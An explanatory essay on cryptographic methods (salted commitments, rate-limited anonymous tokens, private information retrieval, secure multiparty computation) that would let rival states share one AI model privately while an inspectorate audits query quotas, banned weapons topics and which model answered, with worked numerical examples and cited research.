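# Cryptographic tools for private yet auditable queries to a jointly controlled AI

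## What does it mean to keep queries private and still check them?

A jointly controlled AI is an AI system that several states or institutions govern together, under rules that bind all of them. Whoever runs the machines can normally read every question that arrives. Model providers today see everything their users do, as South noted in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025). Competing governments would hardly accept this, because the questions a government asks are a good guide to what it is planning. Yet the same governments would want evidence that no partner is using the shared AI for something the agreement forbids.

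Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, called the general problem "structured transparency". A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a standard, set in advance, of who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets everyone learn the count without learning how a neighbour voted. Cryptographers have built tools that do similar things for computation, and some of these might let rivals share an AI. Whether the tools would work depends on which secrets the rivals want to keep and which checks they want to make, and the words "private" and "auditable" are too vague to specify either.

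### Five members and three rules

Suppose that five members share one powerful AI, a member being any state or institution entitled to put questions to it. Call them A, B, C, D and E. The machines stand on A's territory and A's staff run them, which makes A the host. A is also a rival of the other four. The members have signed an agreement with three rules:

1. The quota: each member may send at most 100 queries a day.
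2. The weapons rule: no member may ask about subjects on an agreed list of weapons topics.
3. The model rule: every answer must come from the model that the members agreed on.

A joint inspectorate, with staff from all five members, acts as auditor and checks that everyone keeps the rules, A included.

South calls a party in A's position an "internal attacker", someone who runs part of the computation and may want to extract data from it or tamper with it. South gives commercial examples, such as a provider who wants to read what users type, or one who secretly runs a smaller model to save money. A could have both motives, and might also want C to get slightly worse answers than A gets.

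### What "private" covers

Member C has several worries about sending a query, the most obvious being that the host will read it. A post office can deliver a letter unopened, but a model has to work on the words of the query. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the standard C would want, which is that only the asker can read the prompt and the answer, end to end. The answer matters as much as the prompt, since a page on centrifuge design gives away the question. For use at scale today, the survey points to trusted execution environments, parts of a processor built to keep their contents from the machine's own operator. Its long-term goal is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it. According to South, the overhead of this is sometimes orders of magnitude above ordinary computation.

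B, D and E might learn about the query too. Encrypting the line between C and the host stops them from listening in, but they can still learn from whatever the system publishes. If the inspectorate announces that the members sent 312 queries yesterday, any four members can add up their own counts and subtract the sum from 312 to get the fifth member's count. Trask and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, output privacy, because even perfect secrecy during a computation doesn't prevent it.

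Handing every query to a trusted inspectorate creates another party that knows everything and must itself be overseen. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. It is worse here because the inspectors come from C's rivals. Companies that use AI agents already face a mild version. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that sending an agent's task and history to an outside safety auditor can itself expose private data.

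Finally, C may want to hide which queries are its own. If the host can tell which anonymous queries came from the same sender, one query that reveals C's identity exposes C as the sender of them all. C therefore also needs unlinkability, which means the host can't tell whether two queries share a sender. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a way for users to pay for language-model queries without linking them to one another. A former Hugging Face engineer replied that the server could still link them by grouping requests by answer length and response time. Another reply was that a long-term user's prompts will reveal who they are, whatever the payment system does. Both objections are stronger in a group of five. A knows which queries are its own, so each of the rest has only four possible senders, and a question about C's harbours reduces the possibilities further. Hiding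 identity therefore does little for the consortium unless the content is hidden as well.

### What "auditable" covers

The inspectorate wants to know who sent each query, what it was about, and which model answered it. It also wants to know how many queries each member sent and whether any were left out of the record.

It rarely needs full answers. To enforce the quota, it needs to know whether anyone passed 100, not the exact count. But evidence for one fact tends to reveal others. Trask and colleagues give the example of a driving licence, which shows a doorman the holder's name and address when he only needs to know that the holder is old enough to come in. Cutting out the date of birth would protect the rest, but no doorman would accept the scrap as proof. Much of the cryptography in this field tries to prove the relevant fact convincingly without revealing the rest.

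Audits also differ in when they happen and who carries them out. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) describes auditability as a controlled relaxation of privacy, in which more power to audit usually requires more trust in whoever holds it. The consortium could, for instance, let the inspectorate learn who sent a query only after a breach.

The question about missing queries is unlike the others, which all concern queries that somebody has recorded.

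### The building blocks

A system proposed for the US courts combines most of the basic tools. US judges often seal the orders that let police demand data from technology companies, so the public cannot tell whether anyone is abusing this power. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which judges, police and companies post cryptographic traces of each step to a public ledger while keeping the contents secret.

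Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If C encrypts a query, anyone tapping the cable sees what looks like random data.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The US standards agency NIST expects approved hash functions to be one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, and collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If C changes even one comma in a stored query, its hash no longer matches the original.

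A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If A signs a receipt for C's query, A cannot later deny receiving the query.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a message without revealing it until its maker opens it. It works like a sealed envelope that C leaves with the inspectors. C cannot change the letter inside, a property called binding, and the inspectors cannot read it until C opens the envelope, a property called hiding.

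A plain hash makes a poor commitment to a short or guessable query because it hides very little. Suppose C posts the hash of a query, and A suspects that the query is one of a million likely questions. A can hash all million in seconds on an ordinary computer and look for a match, without reversing the hash function. To prevent this, C can add a long random string, called a salt, to the query before hashing it, and keep the salt secret until opening the commitment. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an internet standard for signed credentials, recommends at least 128 random bits. A 128-bit salt multiplies A's million guesses by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The standard also requires a new salt for every value, because with a reused salt, identical queries would have identical hashes and A could see that C had repeated a query.

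Even a salted hash hides a query only from an attacker with limited computing power. Frankle and colleagues prefer commitments that hide their contents from an attacker with unlimited computing power, and they cite national security as one case where a leak could be catastrophic. A state that wants its queries to stay secret for fifty years has reason to use such commitments too.

Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that too few pieces reveal nothing about it. For example, the number 42 can be split between two people by giving one a random number, say 88, and the other 54. The last two digits of the sum are 42, but either number alone is compatible with any secret from 0 to 99. In the court proposal, each judge splits a count of surveillance orders into twelve shares, one for each regional appeals circuit. The twelve circuit servers then compute the national total without any server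 seeing any judge's count. This is an example of secure multiparty computation, in which parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other.

How much protection these tools give depends on how the parties behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. For example, A might run the right model but keep copies of the traffic. A malicious party may do anything, so A might also swap the model or delete records. Frankle and colleagues treat the courts as honest-but-curious, and the police and companies as malicious. The consortium should probably assume that A is malicious, along with any member that has a reason to break the weapons rule.

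Parties collude when they pool their secrets even though the protocol assumes they act separately, as when A and B combine their two numbers to recover the 42. A party may be forced to collude. Fett and colleagues warn that a government that issues credentials may have the legal authority to make the businesses that check them report back. A, as a state, could do the same to a contractor who runs the data centre.

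### Where privacy and auditing conflict

A system can limit how many queries each member sends without learning who sent them. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that lets its holder log in anonymously up to n times per period. A member would collect a dispenser of electronic tokens once, and the dispenser would refill itself every period. Each query would use up one token, whose serial number nobody can connect to the member or to the member's other tokens. Setting n to 100 and the period to one day gives the quota of 100 queries a day. A member who sends a 101st query in a day has to reuse a token, so its serial number repeats and anyone holding the two records can compute the member's identity.

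Crapis and Buterin get the same effect with a little school algebra. Each user has a secret key *k*, and each numbered ticket fixes a slope *a*, which the user computes by hashing *k* together with the ticket number. Along with a message, the user sends *x*, the hash of the message, and

*y* = *k* + *a* · *x*.

This is one point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at *k*. A single point is consistent with any key, so it doesn't reveal *k*. If the user uses the same ticket for a second message, the server has two points on the same line and can compute the secret key as *k* = (*y*₁*x*₂ − *y*₂*x*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁). A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing more, lets the server check that the user computed the point correctly.

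The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues also suits a host who is a rival. Members stay anonymous even if the issuer of the tokens and those who check them pool their records, and an extended version prevents those parties from framing an honest member. But the limit holds only if the issuer is honest. If A issued the dispensers, it could give itself a second one.

The weapons rule is different because applying it requires something to examine the content. Crapis and Buterin's design enforces its spending limit with arithmetic, but for forbidden content it relies on the server, which reads the prompt and can destroy part of the user's deposit. This does not help members who do not want A to read anything.

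A check that works like the bomb-sniffing dog that Trask and colleagues mention would help, since the dog reports that a bag is safe and reveals nothing else about it. Luo and colleagues built a version for AI agents, in which an auditor's software scores encrypted inputs. On 1,252 public test cases, it reached an average F1 score of 0.840. (F1 combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of violations caught, and 1 is perfect.) Encryption changed no decisions in the cases they measured, so the errors come from the scorer itself. Their design also relies on a trusted party to put the input into the form that the software scores, and a member who wants to ask about weapons cannot be that party. Encryption also doesn't help when the software flags an innocent query, because the obvious way for C to contest the verdict is to show the query to the inspectors. Such tools can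 reduce the conflict over content a good deal, but I don't expect them to remove it.

The model rule conflicts much less with privacy, because the inspectorate only has to check a computation. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) produces zero-knowledge proofs for language-model inference at 185 and 279 times the speed of two earlier systems. Such a proof can hide the query from the auditor but not from A, who ordinarily needs the query to produce the proof.

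Spot checks take less computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) verifies a small fraction of requests and reports a loss of under 1% in throughput. It targets providers who cheat to save money, and so cheat often. Suppose the inspectorate checks one query in a hundred at random, and each check always spots a wrong model. If A swaps the model for all 400 queries that the other members may send in a day, the checks catch it with a probability of about 98%. But a rival may well prefer to doctor one answer to one important question, which the checks would miss 99 times in 100.

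The remaining case is queries that never reach the record. A tamper-evident log, in which the inspectors can detect any later change or deletion, is fairly easy to reconcile with privacy because it can hold commitments instead of queries. Some information still leaks. Frankle and colleagues note that in a quiet district, the fact that a judge has approved surveillance could be enough to alert a criminal gang. A burst of entries from D shortly before a negotiation would be equally revealing.

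The bigger difficulty is that a log contains only what somebody enters in it. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot make a log match real events, and that police and a company acting together could post nothing. They fall back on the trial, where a judge can ask for the paperwork behind the evidence. The consortium has no equivalent safeguard, because A never has to disclose an answer it obtains in secret. A does not even need an accomplice, since it both submits the queries and runs the machines. Every check on the three rules therefore applies only to the queries that the inspectorate knows about.

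| Rule | What the auditor needs to learn | Kind of tool that might check it | Conflict with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota: at most 100 queries a day per member | Whether any member went over 100 | Anonymous tokens that expose a member who reuses one | Slight: the timing and total number of queries may show |
| Weapons rule: no queries on listed subjects | Whether a query touches the list | A zero-knowledge proof that the query passes an agreed filter; software that scores encrypted queries; a filter inside a trusted execution environment | Serious: something must examine the content, and disputed verdicts may force a member to open the query |
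| Model rule: every answer from the agreed model | Whether that model produced the answer | A zero-knowledge proof of the computation; random spot checks; attestation, a statement signed by hardware saying which software is running | Slight towards the auditor; keeping the query from the host takes a separate tool |

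## Can a member look up a stored answer without revealing which one?

A may already store some of what C wants to know. The consortium could keep an archive of past answers that the members have agreed to share, and the AI may also draw on a library of documents. A can read all of both, but if it also sees which records C opens, it learns about C's plans just as it would from C's questions.

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets C fetch a record without A learning which one. The simplest method is for C to download the whole database and look up the record locally. *Private Information Retrieval*, by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, introduced the problem and proved that, with a single server, no method can transfer less data than this if C's choice must stay hidden even from a server with unlimited computing power.

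Downloading the whole archive of answers may be good enough. Five members each sending 100 queries a day produce 182,500 answers a year. At 10 kilobytes per answer, that is about 1.8 gigabytes, which C could copy overnight. PIR is worth using when the collection is much larger, when it changes too often to keep copying, or when C is allowed to read only some of the records.

### Two servers and eight records

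Chor and colleagues got around their own limit by putting identical copies of the database on two servers. Suppose that A runs one, B runs the other, and the archive has eight records of four bits each:

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0110 | 1011 | 0001 | 1100 | 1010 | 0111 | 1101 | 0011 |

C wants record 5. It tosses a coin for each record to pick a random subset, say {2, 3, 7}, and sends this to A. Then it adds record 5 to the subset, or removes it if it is already there, and sends the result, {2, 3, 5, 7}, to B.

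Each server combines the records in its subset by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. A replies 1011 ⊕ 0001 ⊕ 1101 = 0111, and B, whose subset also includes 1010, replies 1101. C then XORs the two replies to get 0111 ⊕ 1101 = 1010. This is the content of record 5, because records 2, 3 and 7 are in both subsets and cancel out.

Whichever record C wants, A is equally likely to receive any of the 256 possible subsets. The same is true of B, because toggling one element of a random subset gives another random subset. Neither can therefore learn on its own which record C wants, however much computing power it has. But if A and B compare their subsets, they will see that the only difference is record 5, the one C wants.

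The scheme uses little bandwidth when records are long. For a year's archive, C would send each server 182,500 bits, one per record, and get 10 kilobytes back from each. The lookup would take about 66 kilobytes of traffic, compared with 1.8 gigabytes to download the whole archive.

Chor and colleagues expected servers not to dare collude, because getting caught would ruin them, as it would a bank that committed fraud. They also advised users with more to lose than the servers not to rely on this. C is such a user. It could spread the risk over more servers by sending random subsets to A, B and D, then choosing E's subset so that record 5 appears an odd number of times across all four subsets and every other record an even number. Any three of the four servers could then collude without learning which record C wants. But if every member kept a full copy, C could read its own.

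### One server and an encrypted choice

With a single server, C has to rely on encryption that A lacks the computing power to break. A arranges the eight records in a grid, with records 1 to 4 in the top row and 5 to 8 in the bottom. C wants record 5, which is in the first column, so it encrypts each number in the list (1, 0, 0, 0) and sends the encrypted list to A. The encryption lets A add encrypted numbers together and multiply them by numbers it knows, without decrypting anything. A multiplies each row of the grid by the encrypted list, which gives encryptions of records 1 and 5. C decrypts both and discards record 1.

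The fastest schemes use a kind of encryption introduced by the cryptographer Oded Regev. The key is a list **s** of about a thousand secret numbers. To encrypt a message *μ*, C picks a random list **a**, which need not stay secret, and computes

*c* = **a**·**s** + *e* + *Δμ*,

where *e* is a small random error, *Δ* is a large fixed number, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed modulus. C can decrypt by subtracting **a**·**s** and rounding away the error. Without the error, anyone with enough ciphertexts could find **s** by solving linear equations. With it, nobody knows a feasible method, and the assumption that none exists is called learning with errors.

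Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *One Server for the Price of Two*, noticed that the server can do most of the work before anyone asks anything. Call the database grid *D* and let *M* be a public random matrix made up of the lists **a**. C's encrypted query for the column marked by **u** is *M***s** + **e** + *Δ***u**, and the server returns

*D*(*M***s** + **e** + *Δ***u**) = (*DM*)**s** + *D***e** + *Δ*(*D***u**).

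The part that takes the most computation, *DM*, depends on neither the client nor the query, so the server computes it once and gives it to every client as a "hint". C multiplies the hint by its secret key, subtracts the result from the reply and rounds away the error, which leaves *D***u**, the requested column. In this scheme, called SimplePIR, the server performs less than one multiplication and one addition per byte of the database for each lookup.

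### Why the server has to read everything

The SimplePIR server still reads the whole database for every lookup. If A answered C without reading record 3, it would know that C did not want record 3. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin extended this argument to any number of servers in *Reducing the Servers Computation in Private Information Retrieval*. They proved that servers storing only the database must together read, on average, at least as many bits as it contains. The two-server scheme meets this bound exactly, since each server reads half the records on average.

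Beimel and colleagues also showed that servers can read less per request if they compute and store extra values in advance. Server A could split the eight records into two groups of four and store the XOR of every possible subset of each group, 32 values in all. It could then answer any request by reading two of them. But the storage grows quickly, and a small amount of extra storage doesn't help much. With *e* extra bits stored for a database of *n* bits, the servers must still read roughly *n*/(4*e*) bits.

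The preparation can also happen on C's side. C streams the entire database once and keeps only the XORs of many random subsets. When it wants record 5, it finds a stored subset that contains 5, asks the server for the XOR of the other records in it, and XORs the answer with the stored value to recover record 5. The server reads only the records on C's list. This simple version leaks information, because the list never contains the record C wants. Ren, Mughees and Sun (2024), in *Simple and Practical Amortized Sublinear Private Information Retrieval using Dummy Subsets*, fix this by dividing the database into sections. C also sends a dummy list drawn from the sections that the real list misses, so that the two lists together always cover every section, and it sends them in random order.

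### What a lookup costs

Ren and colleagues ran several single-server schemes on the same machine, using an 8-gigabyte database of 32-byte records. The last two columns are averages per lookup and include a share of any repeated download.

| Scheme | Download before the first lookup | Stored by the client | Traffic | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | None | None | 35 KB | 30 s |
| SimplePIR | 353 MB | 353 MB | 688 KB | 1.1 s |
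| Piano | 8 GB | 145 MB | 90 KB | 9.6 ms |
| Ren and colleagues | 8 GB | 100 MB | 47 KB | 4.5 ms |

Piano, by Zhou, Park and colleagues (2023), was the first practical single-server scheme to avoid scanning the whole database for each lookup. On a 100-gigabyte database of 1.6 billion entries, a lookup took under 40 milliseconds of online computation on one core.

These averages make the streaming schemes look better than they would be for a consortium. The scheme by Ren and colleagues needs a new download only after about 655,000 lookups on this database. At 100 lookups a day, C would take 18 years to reach that number, and its traffic in the first year would average about 260 kilobytes per lookup. A state that has just downloaded 8 gigabytes can also keep the data, and then it doesn't need PIR. Another weakness of Piano is that it assumes no adversary influences which records a client requests.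 Ren and colleagues point out that such an adversary can make lookups fail, which may compromise privacy if the client reacts visibly. A could try this by publishing reports that C is sure to look up.

SimplePIR is limited mainly by how fast a processor can read memory. It handles about 10 gigabytes per second per core, and on a 1-gigabyte database it needs a 121-megabyte hint and 242 kilobytes per query. If the archive grows every day, clients have to keep downloading parts of the hint again. *YPIR* (Menon and Wu, 2024) removes the hint by having the server compress its reply, using a key that the client sends with the query. On a 32-gigabyte database, YPIR reads 12.1 gigabytes per second per core, so fetching one tiny record takes one core under three seconds and uses 2.5 megabytes of traffic. On the same database, SimplePIR reads 12.5 gigabytes per second and uses 1.5 megabytes, but clients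 must first download a 724-megabyte hint. YPIR can also answer several clients in one pass through memory, which raises its effective speed to 16 gigabytes per second with four clients.

Newer systems keep YPIR's advantage and are more efficient. Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *InsPIRe*, combine high throughput with small queries and no advance download. *ZipPIR* (2026) reports running at least 20% faster than YPIR, and more than twice as fast for some database sizes, after a one-time setup message of 400 bytes. *IVE* (2025) presents a chip design with up to 18.7 times the average throughput of the best batched PIR on graphics processors, and *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (2026) uses accelerators built into ordinary server processors, on databases of up to 64 gigabytes. These systems still scan the full database, which *VIPIR* (2026) identifies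 as unavoidable unless clients do extensive preprocessing, and as a heavy load on memory. For text archives of this size, though, a consortium of states could easily afford the machines.

### Searching without knowing the record number

So far C has known the number of the record it wants, but usually it will know only the subject. Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, built a search engine whose servers never see the search terms. It represents each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. C computes the embedding of its question on its own machine and uses a downloaded table of cluster centres to find the nearest of several thousand clusters of documents. It then encrypts the embedding and sends it to the servers, which score the documents without decrypting it. C decrypts the scores for its cluster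 and uses an ordinary PIR lookup to fetch the addresses of the best matches.

A Tiptoe search of 360 million web pages took 2.7 seconds on 45 servers. It used 145 core-seconds of computing and 56.9 mebibytes of traffic, and most of the traffic was sent before the user typed anything. On a standard benchmark, Tiptoe ranked the best document 7.7th on average, while a leading system that reads the query ranked it 2.3rd. Tiptoe handles concepts better than exact strings such as addresses, so C might find "port logistics" more easily than the name of a particular ship.

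Similar methods can support retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant texts and gives them to a language model along with the question. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a small, fixed number of PIR lookups to find texts that share words with the question. The client then fetches the embeddings of those texts and ranks them on its own machine. The server learns neither the words nor which entries the client read.

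Neither the search nor the lookup hides that C is using the system. Tiptoe's servers can see when and how often a client searches, which can reveal as much as the timing of entries in a log.

### Altered records and greedy readers

A malicious host might give C a false record. Suppose the inspectorate signs every record when it enters the archive, so that C can check what it receives. A can exploit this check by altering only record 5 and waiting to see whether C complains. With the single-server grid, C notices the change only if it wanted record 5, so A learns from a complaint which record C was reading.

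Authenticated PIR, also called verifiable PIR, has to prevent both problems. C must either get the genuine record or reject the reply, and whether C rejects must not depend on which record it wanted. The two-server scheme comes close if B is honest. If A alters record 5 in its own copy, C's result is wrong whenever A's random subset contains record 5, which happens half the time regardless of which record C wants. With one server, A can publish a commitment to the whole database and prove with each reply that it used that database for the entire calculation. C then rejects the reply if A has cheated anywhere. Researchers are still trying to make such checks efficient, as in *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (2026). Even a perfect check only shows that the record matches the committed archive, so C will still receive a false answer if A originally put one there.

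Readers can also cheat by retrieving more than one record. In the two-server scheme, C could send {5} to A and {6} to B and get both records. SimplePIR reveals even more, because a client can recover a whole column from one query, as *Amora* (2026) notes. Symmetric PIR protects the database as well, by ensuring that C learns only one record. As a step towards this in the two-server scheme, A and B can XOR their replies with the same fresh random string, which C does not know. C then learns nothing from either reply alone, but the string cancels out when C combines them. This limits C to one record's worth of information, but C could still get the XOR of several records by sending improperly chosen subsets, and a complete scheme has to prevent this.

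A single server can instead encrypt each record under a different key and let C obtain one key by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver gets one of the sender's messages and the sender doesn't learn which. *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (2026) cites a proof from 2000 that any single-server PIR without preprocessing that needs less traffic than a full download can be used to build oblivious transfer.

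### Enforcing rules on a lookup nobody can see

Suppose C may read everything in the archive except a set of reports on weapons. The server can enforce this restriction even though the inspectorate cannot check which record C took. The server can identify C as the requester and run the lookup on a version of the archive in which the forbidden records are blank. If C asks for one of them, it gets zeros, and nobody else learns that it tried. With SimplePIR, each version needs its own hint, because a hint computed from the full archive could leak information about the forbidden records. Authenticated PIR would let the inspectorate approve a commitment to C's version, so that A could not secretly blank out other records.

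Sometimes the list of permitted records must also stay hidden. In *P²RAG* (2026), a user may retrieve only the documents that match their search, and the two servers must enforce this without learning which ones match. The servers hold the list of matches as secret shares, with a 1 for each permitted document and a 0 for every other document. They multiply the lookup result by this list, so any document that isn't permitted comes out as zero.

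A limit on the number of lookups is also easy to enforce if members identify themselves, since PIR doesn't hide how often they ask. It is harder to enforce rules about which answers they read, such as a limit of ten reports per member on the same reactor. C would have to prove in zero knowledge that its hidden request obeys the rule. If the inspectorate wants a list of everyone who opened a particular file, it cannot use PIR for that file, because PIR hides which file each member opens.

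None of these rules restricts A, which hosts the archive and can read it without sending a request. To restrict A too, the members would have to encrypt the archive or split it between servers, as *P²RAG* does.

### Why a fresh question is different

PIR can only retrieve a record that already exists. When C asks the AI something new, the model has to compute an answer from C's words.

In principle, A could run the model on every possible question beforehand and store the answers. Chor and colleagues discuss a related problem, instance hiding, in which a user wants the value of a function *f* at a secret input *i*. One can think of this as fetching the *i*-th entry from a table of all the values of *f*, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word questions. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, 10³⁰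 would remain, and the server would have to read all the answers for each lookup unless it had prepared and stored even more data in advance.

A fixed list of questions is feasible. If the members agreed on a million standard questions, with answers of 10 kilobytes each, the table would take up 10 gigabytes, well within the range of current PIR. C could look up any of the stored answers privately, but it could not ask a follow-up question or add details of its own situation. It would also reveal its interests if it were the only member to propose a question for the list.

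Private document search has the same limit. C can fetch the right texts without A knowing which, but a model must then process them together with C's question. C could use a smaller model on its own machines. To use the shared one, C has to send the question to A, and A must be able to run the model on words it cannot read.

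## Can the AI answer a question that nobody else can read?

In principle it can, because a language model works by arithmetic. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (unrelated to the anonymous tokens that enforce the quota). It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers of additions, multiplications and a few other functions. The result is the next token of the answer, and the model repeats the process for each token after that. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. If machines can add and multiply numbers while those numbers stay hidden, they can do most of the model's computation.

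Secure multiparty computation (MPC) splits every number between several machines. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) encrypts the numbers and lets one machine compute on them in encrypted form. Engineers have used both methods to run models with billions of weights, but much more slowly than without the protection.

### Multiplying numbers that neither server knows

Suppose A and B each run a server, and C wants them to multiply 7 by 6. C splits each number into two random-looking shares, one for each server. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The servers also need shares of a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, all unrelated to C's query. Here the triple is (3, 5, 15).

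| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 7 | 60 | 48 |
| *y* | 6 | 90 | 17 |
| *a* | 3 | 20 | 84 |
| *b* | 5 | 33 | 73 |
| *c* | 15 | 71 | 45 |

Each server can add its own shares without communicating with the other. A gets 60 + 90 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101, and B gets 48 + 17 = 65. Together these make 114, which is 13 modulo 101, the sum of 7 and 6. The servers can also multiply a secret number by a number they both know without communicating.

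Multiplying two hidden numbers takes an exchange of messages:

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*. A gets 40, and B gets −36, which is 65. They swap these results and add them to get *α* = *x* − *a* = 4.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. A gets 57, B gets 45, and the sum is *β* = *y* − *b* = 1.
3. Each server computes its share of the product from *α*, *β* and its shares of the triple. A gets 71 + 4·33 + 1·20 + 4·1 = 227, which is 25. B gets 45 + 4·73 + 1·84 = 421, which is 17.

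The two results add up to 42. The method works because *x* = *a* + *α* and *y* = *b* + *β*, so that, in the form that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, give it,

*xy* = *c* + *αb* + *βa* + *αβ*.

Both servers know the last term, so only one adds it. A learns nothing about *x* from seeing *α* = 4, because *a* could be any number from 0 to 100. The servers must throw the triple away afterwards. If they reused *a* to hide a later number and got a difference of 6, they would know that if the earlier number was 7, the later one was 9.

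Many systems get the triples from a trusted dealer, who takes no part in the computation itself. If the dealer told A the value of *a*, A could work out *x*, so the dealer must not collude with either server. The servers can instead make the triples jointly, using heavier cryptography that takes longer.

### Why softmax is expensive

Large multiplications suit this method well, because the servers can use triples made of whole matrices and finish each matrix multiplication with one exchange. Other steps suit it badly. Language models score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. If the highest score is *m*, softmax replaces each score *x*ᵢ with

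exp(*x*ᵢ − *m*) / (exp(*x*₁ − *m*) + … + exp(*x*ₙ − *m*)).

The servers therefore have to find a maximum, compute exponentials and divide. Even comparing two numbers is awkward, because the shares don't show which secret is larger. In the table above, A's share of 6 is larger than its share of 7. A common solution is to convert the shares into shares of binary digits and compare the digits, which takes several exchanges between the servers. Finding the largest of 512 scores by comparing them in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair takes nine rounds of such comparisons.

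Division takes repeated multiplication. To compute 1/0.8, for example, the servers can start from the guess *y* = 1 and replace *y* with *y*(2 − 0.8*y*) several times, which gives 1.2, then 1.248, then 1.249997. The servers must finish each step before starting the next.

In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) ran Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, in CrypTen, an MPC system from 2021. With a 512-token prompt and two Nvidia A100 processors, generating one output token took 429 seconds and 702 gigabytes of traffic. Softmax took 200 seconds of this, and the other nonlinear functions took 115. Everything else took the remaining quarter of the time, including the matrix multiplications, which take most of the time when a model runs without MPC.

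Zhao and Fang reduced the total to 194 seconds with hardly any change in the model's quality. They noticed that the most extreme values inside the model occur at a few tokens, such as full stops and line breaks. They put these tokens in front of every prompt, where the provider can process them in advance. The remaining values stay in a narrower range, so approximations that need less computation are accurate enough, and the servers can look for the maximum in only a few likely places.

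### Doing the work before the question arrives

Function secret sharing moves much of the communication to an offline phase, before C asks anything. Suppose the servers want to know whether a hidden number *x* between 0 and 7 is at least 4. A dealer picks a random number, say 3, and writes the answers for all eight possible values of *x* in a table, shifted by three places. It splits the table between the servers by XOR, so that neither half alone reveals anything. If *x* is 6, the servers reveal only *x* + 3 modulo 8, which is 1, and each looks up entry 1 in its own half. If A finds 0 and B finds 1, the XOR is 1, which means *x* is at least 4.

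The table would be impractically long for numbers of realistic size, so function secret sharing replaces each half with a key from which a server can compute any entry. A comparison takes very little communication once the question arrives.

The keys are large, and the servers can use each one only once. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems for running language models and similar networks privately. They put the keys for SIGMA, a well-known system of this kind, at 255 to 419 gigabytes per query for models of 7 to 13 billion weights. A consortium could send keys overnight and use them by day, but it might run out if a crisis prompted unusually many questions. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, tested a small image model over a slow network and found that throughput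 fell from about 6 queries per second to 0.4 when the keys ran out.

### A model that no member can run alone

The five members could run the servers themselves and split the model's weights as well as the queries. Each member would hold one additive share of every weight. To ask something, C would split its query into five shares, keep one and send the others to A, B, D and E. The five servers would compute the answer together and send C their shares of it, which only C could combine.

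If the servers follow the protocol, C's query stays secret even if the other four members pool everything they have, because they still lack C's share. For the same reason, four members together can't reconstruct the model's weights.

Splitting the weights into shares also restrains A, which could ask unrecorded questions if it held the whole model. With shared weights, every multiplication needs the other members' machines, so A can't get an answer without the others noticing that someone is using the model. Each member can count A's queries as it counts everyone else's. The protection fails if a complete copy of the model survives. Whoever trained the model once had all the weights, and splitting them doesn't prove that the original was deleted.

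Additive sharing also lets any member shut down the service by switching off its server. Shamir's secret sharing avoids this by using a curve instead of a sum. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree *t*, each party gets one point on the curve, and any *t* + 1 points determine the curve. If *t* is 2, any three members can keep the model running while two are offline, but they can also reconstruct the weights, read C's queries and run the model in secret. If A, B and D are allies, C and E would do better to insist on additive shares and accept the risk of a shutdown.

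Five-party computing also takes more communication and time than the published figures suggest. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 43 involve only two parties or a client and a server. When five servers reveal an intermediate value such as *α* directly to one another, they send 20 messages, compared with two messages for two servers. The five servers would probably be in different countries, which would make each exchange take longer.

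### When a server cheats

So far the servers have followed the protocol, but a malicious B could add 10 to its share of the product. C would then get 25 + 27 = 52 instead of 42 and have no way to detect the error. Since B knows how the model works, it might be able to bias an answer without reading it.

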